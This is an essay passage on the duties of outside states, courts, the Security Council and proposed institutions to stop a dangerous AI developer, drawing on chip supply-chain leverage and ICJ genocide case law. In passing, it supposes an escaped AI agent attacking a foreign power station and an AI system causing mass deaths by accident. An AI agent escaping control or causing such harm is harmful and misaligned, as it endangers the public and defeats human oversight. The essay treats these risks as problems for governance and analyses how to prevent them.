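Several countries could interrupt the supply of advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that developers use to train leading models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of these chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals, and China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which the electronics industry needs.

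These kinds of leverage work at very different speeds. If the Netherlands stopped exports of ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, so a developer might not notice for years. A halt to chip deliveries could slow a developer within months, but it could go on using the chips it already had. A government can have a large data centre on its territory switched off the same day, but it is then a host state rather than an outsider. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building very large data centres with American companies. If one of those companies trained a dangerous system there, the Emirates would have a host state's duty to prevent the harm.

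If D were a Chinese company, the United States would rank first among outside states for capacity. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, let its export licence lapse in 2019. Such measures are therefore possible, and these countries can bear the cost. But they adopted the restrictions largely to keep a military and technological lead, which makes it harder to persuade China that a further halt is about safety. The restrictions also leave them less to bargain with, because they can't threaten to stop selling what they already refuse to sell.

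A suitable outsider is harder to find if D is American. The United States is then the host state, and its control over chip design gives it even more power to act. Taiwan probably ranks first among the outsiders for both contribution and capacity. But it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so cutting off American developers would put its own people at risk. The low-cost proviso plausibly excuses it from doing so alone. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Washington could therefore retaliate quickly, while the Dutch measure would take years to work. China could withhold its metals, but the American government would almost certainly see this as an attack by a rival.

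So no outside state could stop an American developer with as little loss to itself as A would suffer in stopping D. When we rank states by capacity, we have to ask what each could do without losing more than it can reasonably bear. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be in a stronger position if they acted together, since the United States could punish any one of them but would struggle to replace all four.

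### If A refuses

Suppose A has the strongest duty but announces that it will keep selling chips to D. B and C can't take over A's task because neither makes chips. B can still press S harder for inspections, or press A to change its mind. Since A is helping D as well as failing to stop it, B has good reason to complain.

In other cases one state could do another's share. Suppose S offers to suspend D's training until outsiders have paid $600 million for safer facilities, though S ought to pay for them itself. C is too poor to contribute. A has 20 million taxpayers and B has 10 million, all equally well off, so a fair division is $20 per taxpayer. If A refuses, must B's taxpayers pay the whole sum, at $60 each?

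Philosophers discuss this problem through an example from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are on the shore, each of whom could save all ten. Nine adults walk away. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, describe one view on which it makes no difference why the tenth adult is alone. On this view, she must save as many children as she can without unreasonable sacrifice, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had kept the others from reaching the pond.

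L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and Miller have each defended the rival view that she owes only her fair share. They give different reasons:

- Miller points out that the nine adults, unlike a tree, are moral agents. The failure is theirs, so it is wrong to make her bear the cost of it.
- Murphy thinks the duty to rescue belongs to everyone who is in a position to help, taken together. Each person owes only what a fair division of the whole task would give them.
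- Cohen worries about temptation. If people know that somebody with a more tender conscience will make up the difference, they have less reason to do their part.

Miller's point doesn't seem to settle the matter. If a man has been stabbed, his attacker is responsible for the wound, but a passer-by should still call an ambulance. Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise two objections to Murphy. First, if one adult arrives at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, there is no obvious moment at which to divide the task. Second, if the original division fixed everyone's duty and one adult saved all ten children, the other nine adults would each still have to save a child, though none would be left in the water. So what we owe can shrink because of what others do, and it is hard to see why it can't also grow.

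The fair-share view has another difficulty in the case of D. If S had controlled D properly, no outsider would have had to do anything, so the original fair share of A, B and C was nothing. A strict version of the view would therefore excuse every outsider whenever a host state fails. Miller doesn't accept that, since he thinks responsibility passes to outsiders when a state fails its people. He could say that fair shares apply only among the outsiders, but then he would need to explain why the task should be divided again when S fails but not when A does.

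The two sides are closer than this suggests. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, and Miller thinks the last adult at the pond has a humanitarian duty, though not a duty of justice, to save the other children. They disagree mainly about whether anyone may enforce the extra duty. Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* defends an enforceable duty to take up the slack under certain conditions. Kuosmanen's *Global protection of the right to asylum and partial compliance* (2012) similarly argues that citizens of states that do their part for refugees can owe more than their fair share as a matter of justice. If nobody may enforce the extra duty, B's government might have to seek the other $40 per person through donations instead of taxes.

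*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) seems to give the most convincing account of the unfairness. Suppose two children are drowning and a man and a woman could easily save one each. The man does nothing, and the woman just manages to save both. He has wronged both the child he should have saved and the woman who had to do his work. It is unfair that she had to do more, but he caused the unfairness, not the principle that required her to save the second child. On this account, B must pay the full $600 million, as long as $60 per taxpayer is a reasonable cost, and A has wronged B by leaving it to pay an extra $400 million.

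States that shirk together can each claim to have made no difference. In another of Finley's examples, six children are drowning, and each of three adults could easily save two of them and could save three at most. Two adults, Smith and Jones, do nothing, so the third saves three. Jones says that if he had helped, he and the third adult would have saved three each, so the third adult would have been no better off. Smith can say the same. Finley answers with Alvin Goldman's account of voting, on which everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote was decisive. By the same reasoning, two chip-making states that both refuse to join an embargo share responsibility for the burden on a third state.

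Finley also describes the 2013 sinking of a boat carrying about 500 migrants off the Italian island of Lampedusa, in which more than 300 of them died. Italy then used its navy for a rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which Finley says people credit with saving some 200,000 lives in about a year. Italy found the cost too high and appealed to the rest of the European Union, whose border agency replaced the programme with one that critics say focused on border control. Thousands of people a year continued to die or disappear at sea. A state may have a duty to do more than its share when other states don't do theirs, but the people in danger can't rely on it to do so for long.

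### Can a group have a duty that its members don't?

Lango himself calls it a "moral paradox" that a state may have to intervene even though each of its citizens is free to refuse to take part. Steinhoff replies that a paradoxical conclusion usually means something is wrong with the argument. He thinks assigning a duty to a group looks like "philosophical voodoo" unless its members have duties that would lead to a rescue.

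Walzer holds a view close to Lango's. According to Nardin, Walzer thinks states may have a duty to intervene but should send only volunteers, because individuals have no duty to risk their lives unless they choose to. Nardin asks how a government can do its duty without using the people and money at its command.

A group can have a duty to do something that each member may decline to do in person. For example, nobody in a town has a duty to become a firefighter, but a town that could afford a fire brigade and has none is failing its residents. The town can raise wages until enough people apply, and the residents have a duty to fund those wages. This also meets Steinhoff's condition, because the residents' duty to pay would lead to rescues. If nobody will join at any reasonable wage, the town has no duty to send firefighters.

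A's embargo is easier still, because it needs no volunteers and A only has to decide who pays. Collins argues that how a state divides the cost of a duty among its members can depend on how the duty arose. If A must act because its companies supplied D, their shareholders should perhaps pay more than other taxpayers, but everyone should contribute if A must act simply because it can.

Groups of states raise a harder problem because they have no common government. Miller imagines a river that is fast but not too deep, where bystanders could reach a drowning man by forming a human chain. Nobody has to wade in alone and risk drowning, but each bystander should offer to join hands with the others.

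The political theorist Toni Erskine develops an account of this kind for coalitions of states. She argues that a state or a formal international organisation can have duties of its own, because it has procedures for making decisions and keeps its identity as its members change. A coalition that forms for a single crisis usually lacks these features, so it can't have the duty itself. But its members can do things together that none of them could do alone, so each may have a duty to help form the coalition and to do its part once it exists.

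It seems that none of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands has to cut off an American developer alone, but that, if the evidence were strong enough, each would have to find out whether the others would join it.

Miller warns that such groups often fail. States try to contribute as little as possible, and they may disagree about how much risk to accept. When countries were assembling a force of 15,000 peacekeepers for southern Lebanon in 2006, France at first promised 200 troops, and raised this to 2,000 only after considerable pressure. But offering to join an embargo if the others do is a much smaller burden than sending troops, and a state can make the offer privately. The low-cost proviso may excuse Taiwan from acting alone, but it hardly excuses any of the four from making that offer.

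## What must the international community do together?

No treaty obliges Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to offer each other a joint embargo against a dangerous AI developer. States have accepted a legal duty of roughly this kind only for genocide. Forlati notes that it isn't always clear how far their commitments to prevent genocide are legally binding. But the 1948 Genocide Convention is a treaty, and in Article I states undertook to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The ICJ has held that this duty extends beyond a state's own borders.

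### The duty to prevent genocide

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), which concerned the Srebrenica massacre. Serbia had for years armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces that carried it out. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had committed it or been complicit in it.

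Under the court's test, the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the likely killers, and so on its distance from them and its political, military and financial ties to them. This is a duty of due diligence like the one S owes, but it rests on influence instead of territory. As some lawyers complained, the judges replaced the familiar test of jurisdiction with a much vaguer one, but the familiar test would have excused Serbia because Srebrenica is in Bosnia.

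Serbia couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The judges reasoned that several states might together prevent a genocide that none of them could prevent alone, so each has to do its part. Under a similar rule for AI, Japan couldn't excuse itself by saying that a Japanese embargo alone would achieve nothing.

The same uncertainty did help Serbia on reparations. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, the judges awarded none because there was no evidence that the massacre resulted from Serbia's failure to use its influence. A state can therefore break this duty without having to pay reparations.

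The judges added that a state may act only within the limits of international law, so the duty to prevent genocide doesn't authorise an invasion. When Russia claimed in 2022 to be stopping a genocide in Ukraine, the court doubted that the Convention allows a state to use force on its own for that purpose. As in Glanville's argument, these limits affect only how a state fulfils its duty.

### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

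On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

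Myanmar had also failed to prevent genocide by civilians acting alongside its soldiers. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judges confirmed the 2007 test, including that a serious risk triggers the duty to prevent genocide, and said that a state may not wait until a genocide is complete.

However, they dropped the court's 2007 holding that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. The majority now says responsibility doesn't depend on a finding of genocide, according to N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, which relays a Guardian report. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, likewise takes the new ruling to mean that a serious risk may be enough. The change seems right, because a lock-keeper who opens the sluice above a swimming boy does wrong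 even if the boy happens to climb out in time.

Judge Peter Tomka found the new reading baffling. According to N1, he warned that it could politicise the court and put more responsibility on powerful states to intervene, because they have the most influence. He is right that the burden will fall unevenly, but that follows from the 2007 test, under which a state's duty already depended on its influence. The duty also never requires unlawful force, and powerful states can do a great deal by other means.

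Neither judgment concerned a state like A. Serbia was very close to the killers, and Myanmar failed to stop people on its own territory. Nicaragua's pending case against Germany is a better comparison because it concerns a supplier. Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its support for Israel, including arms exports. Germany has asked the judges to dismiss the case, arguing that they lack jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026). Observers expected a ruling on jurisdiction by the end of 2026. If the case goes ahead, the court may have to decide what duties a state has when its exports might contribute to mass killing.

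### What a treaty on AI would have to add

If the government of S were using D's system to select members of a minority to kill, A would have a legal duty to use its influence to prevent the killing, and halting chip sales would be an obvious way to do so. But nobody in our case intends to destroy a group, so the Convention doesn't apply. A could therefore be legally required to stop selling chips to prevent S from murdering 10,000 people, yet free to keep selling them when D might accidentally kill a million.

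A treaty could keep the court's test but change what triggers the duty. States would have to act on a serious risk of mass death from an AI system, even if no one intended the deaths. They would also need to agree in advance on who decides whether such a risk exists, because otherwise any government could accuse a rival's laboratory of posing one. Findings from a standing group of evaluators, chosen by all the parties, would be harder to dismiss than those of a foreign intelligence service.

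The treaty should also specify more clearly who does what. If a state's duty is measured by its influence, the Netherlands still can't tell whether to act before Taiwan does. The parties could agree that chip suppliers will suspend deliveries within a week of an adverse finding, and that the other parties will compensate them and share the cost of any retaliation.

The treaty should let any party go to court. The Gambia, in West Africa, had suffered no injury itself when it sued Myanmar over the genocide of the Rohingya. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that no country without a direct connection to the alleged crimes had brought such a case before. The judges also allowed The Gambia to claim reparations on behalf of the Rohingya. C has little that S or D needs, but it could still sue S under such a treaty.

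The Gambia's case against Myanmar also shows how a court can deal with a state that hides evidence. The judges were more willing to draw inferences because Myanmar controlled the evidence, as the court had been with Albania in the *Corfu Channel* case, but they still required The Gambia to prove its case.

Going to court takes years. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 and waited seven years for judgment. In South Africa's case against Israel, the last written arguments aren't due until May 2029, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). An AI system could be trained, copied and replaced several times in that period. Interim orders are more promising, since the court issued them against Myanmar within about ten weeks. But Myanmar didn't fully obey them, and the court later found that Myanmar had failed to preserve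 evidence.

The hardest problem is getting states to consent to a court's jurisdiction. The United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations that prevent other states from taking them to the ICJ under it without their agreement. If an AI treaty allowed the same reservation, the two leading host states could each block any court from hearing a claim against them under the treaty.

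### A Council that may act but need not

The Security Council can impose binding measures on every state once it finds a threat to the peace, so it doesn't have to wait for a new treaty. It has interpreted that phrase broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. The Council could similarly require every state to license large AI training runs.

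The UN Security Council has no clear legal duty to act against AI-enabled mass harms. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and requires it to decide whether a threat exists, but lets Council members choose which measures to take. No court can order them to vote for sanctions.

Members of the UN Security Council still have their own duties as states. Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued in 2008 that a permanent member might break its duty to prevent genocide by using its veto. The argument is stronger now that the ICJ has confirmed that a state's duty grows with its influence, since few things give a state more influence than a veto. But no court has accepted the argument, and it wouldn't cover an AI accident.

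The United States and China, the two leading host states, are permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto sanctions or force against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on peaceful settlement. Either state could also use its veto to protect S if S were its ally.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate any veto within ten working days. It can also recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, under a procedure it adopted in 1950. For example, it could urge its members to stop selling chips to D, though it couldn't order them to.

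### Libya, Syria and Myanmar

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters in Libya, and he threatened to hunt down his opponents house by house. On 17 March, as his army approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted for the resolution and none against, while China, Russia, Brazil, Germany and India abstained. French, British and American aircraft soon stopped the advance, but NATO went on bombing until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

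Defenders of the operation say that Libyans couldn't be safe while Gaddafi ruled. Critics say that NATO turned a mandate to protect people into a war to change a government. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that Britain's government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. It also found that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change.

Syria suffered partly as a result. That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador said the Council couldn't consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia later vetoed more than a dozen other resolutions on Syria. The UN's human rights office estimates that over 300,000 civilians died in the war's first ten years. Russia would probably have protected the Syrian government anyway, since it was an ally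 that gave Russia a naval base. But Libya gave Russia a respectable argument, and may help explain why Brazil, India and South Africa abstained instead of supporting the October resolution.

In Myanmar the Security Council did very little. It issued a statement in November 2017, when hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had already fled, and its first resolution on the country's crisis, adopted only in December 2022, imposed no sanctions. Other states didn't need the Security Council's permission to do more. The Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) recommended that South-East Asian governments reassess their diplomatic and economic relations with Myanmar.

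#### Selectivity and pretext

Critics of R2P say it protects people only where the great powers have no reason to object. The record largely supports this criticism. But the failure to protect people in Syria doesn't show that it was wrong to protect people in Benghazi. We should blame a lifeguard who rescues only the swimmers she likes for leaving the others in the water, but we shouldn't blame her for the rescues.

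This reply works less well for AI, because stopping one developer may move its work to a competitor, whereas stopping one massacre doesn't cause another elsewhere. If the Council acted against D but exempted a permanent member's company that was training an equally dangerous system, D's engineers and customers might go to that company, in which case the selective measure would have protected hardly anyone.

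Critics also fear that governments will use protection as a pretext, as many think NATO did in Libya. Brazil responded in 2011 by proposing "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how states used the authority it gave them. An authorisation against D could go further by covering only one training run, expiring after 90 days unless the Council renewed it, and ending as soon as inspectors reported that the system was safe or that D had stopped.

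Such limits would make abuse harder, but governments also have to believe that others will respect the limits. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 North Korea said that persuading him to disarm had been a trick to prepare for an attack. S may see a request to inspect D's laboratory the same way. An intervener that goes beyond its mandate therefore makes it harder to protect people in the next crisis.

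### When no institution can do the job

If children fall into the cyclist's canal every summer and passers-by can't always save them, the residents should put lifebelts along the bank and agree on who will check them.

Henry Shue, whose idea of default duties Glanville borrowed, made a similar argument in a 1988 article on how institutions mediate our duties to strangers. None of us can protect everyone whose rights are in danger. Institutions make this work more efficient and give people some respite from it so they can live their own lives. Where no institution can carry out a duty, Shue thinks one of our most important duties is to create one that can or reform those that exist.

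Onora O'Neill complains that victims have nobody in particular to claim protection from. The argument addresses this, because an institution can assign the duty to protect them. Nobody has been assigned the duty to build the institution either, but that problem is less serious, because someone has to call the first meeting, it hardly matters who, and doing so takes little effort. Canada, for example, set up the commission that devised R2P, and The Gambia took Myanmar to court with the support of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

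Governments can also misuse Shue's argument by discussing new institutions instead of helping people who are in danger now. His argument doesn't excuse this, because the duty to build an institution is additional to the duty to help those people. If A can protect people by halting its deliveries, it must do so without waiting for a treaty.

A useless institution may be worse than none, because people may rely on it and stop looking for other help. So we should ask whether an institution could find out about a danger like D's, and whether it could make anyone act.

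### What exists at the end of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* and an annual *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's 40 expert members summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not prescribe policies, and their remit excludes military AI. The United States voted against appointing them. The dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments and others exchange views. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose obligations on S or D.

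The panel could still become important to courts. The ICJ relied heavily on the UN's climate panel in its 2025 opinion on greenhouse gases, and a court deciding whether S ignored a real danger would need a similar source on AI. But the AI panel has no right to test an unreleased system, so it would probably learn about D's system from published reports.

National AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Members compare AI testing methods and run joint exercises. The network has no powers of its own over developers. It would learn about D's system only if a member had tested it and was willing to share the results.

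The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI. In announcements that appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the Americans called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments were to continue the dialogue around a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

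The September announcements don't oblige either country to stop a developer, admit an inspector or report a particular incident. The hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as China mistaking an escaped American AI agent's attack on one of its power stations for an act of war. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and the hotline won't make companies report incidents sooner. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the breach of the Medicare portal.

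### An agency and a fund

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence in May 2023. The authority would inspect systems above some level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies use them. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General considered the idea in 2024 but didn't recommend an agency at that stage. It said governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

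The IAEA's history suggests what such an agency could do. Its inspectors can visit sites that a state has agreed to open, and its board can report a state to the Security Council for breaking the rules. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors before 1991, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Such an agency can detect dangers more reliably than any present AI body, but it depends on the Council to compel states to act.

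An agency might be able to inspect AI development by tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. But a finished model is easy to copy, so the agency would have to begin its inspections before training started.

| Institution | Could it find out about D's system? | Could it make anyone act? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Mostly from published evidence | No |
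| Network of safety institutes | Only if a member has tested the system and shares the results | No |
| US–China dialogue | Only if one government tells the other | No |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Yes, if S has agreed to inspections | Only through the Security Council or member states |
| Compensation fund | Yes, if it inspects those who pay into it | It could make D pay more for dangerous work |

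A compensation fund would help when a disaster costs more than the developer can pay. Oil shipping already has one. When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays up to a limit, and an international fund covers further losses up to a higher limit. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into the fund. A similar fund for AI could charge companies that train the largest models, and victims in C could claim from it without suing D in the courts of S.

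If every developer paid the same, however, the fund would encourage carelessness. Suppose ten developers share the cost of any disaster equally. One of them, D, can save $50 million by skimping on containment, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of a $20 billion disaster, or $200 million in expected losses. D's share of those losses is only $20 million, so it gains $30 million by skimping. To remove the temptation, the fund would have to raise D's contribution by more than $30 million whenever it skimped, and it would need inspectors to detect the skimping.

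States could also pool money to protect each other from retaliation. If the Netherlands joined an embargo and American retaliation cost it $4 billion, an agreement to split such losses equally with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would reduce its share to $1 billion. The four could sign such an agreement without the consent of the United States or China.
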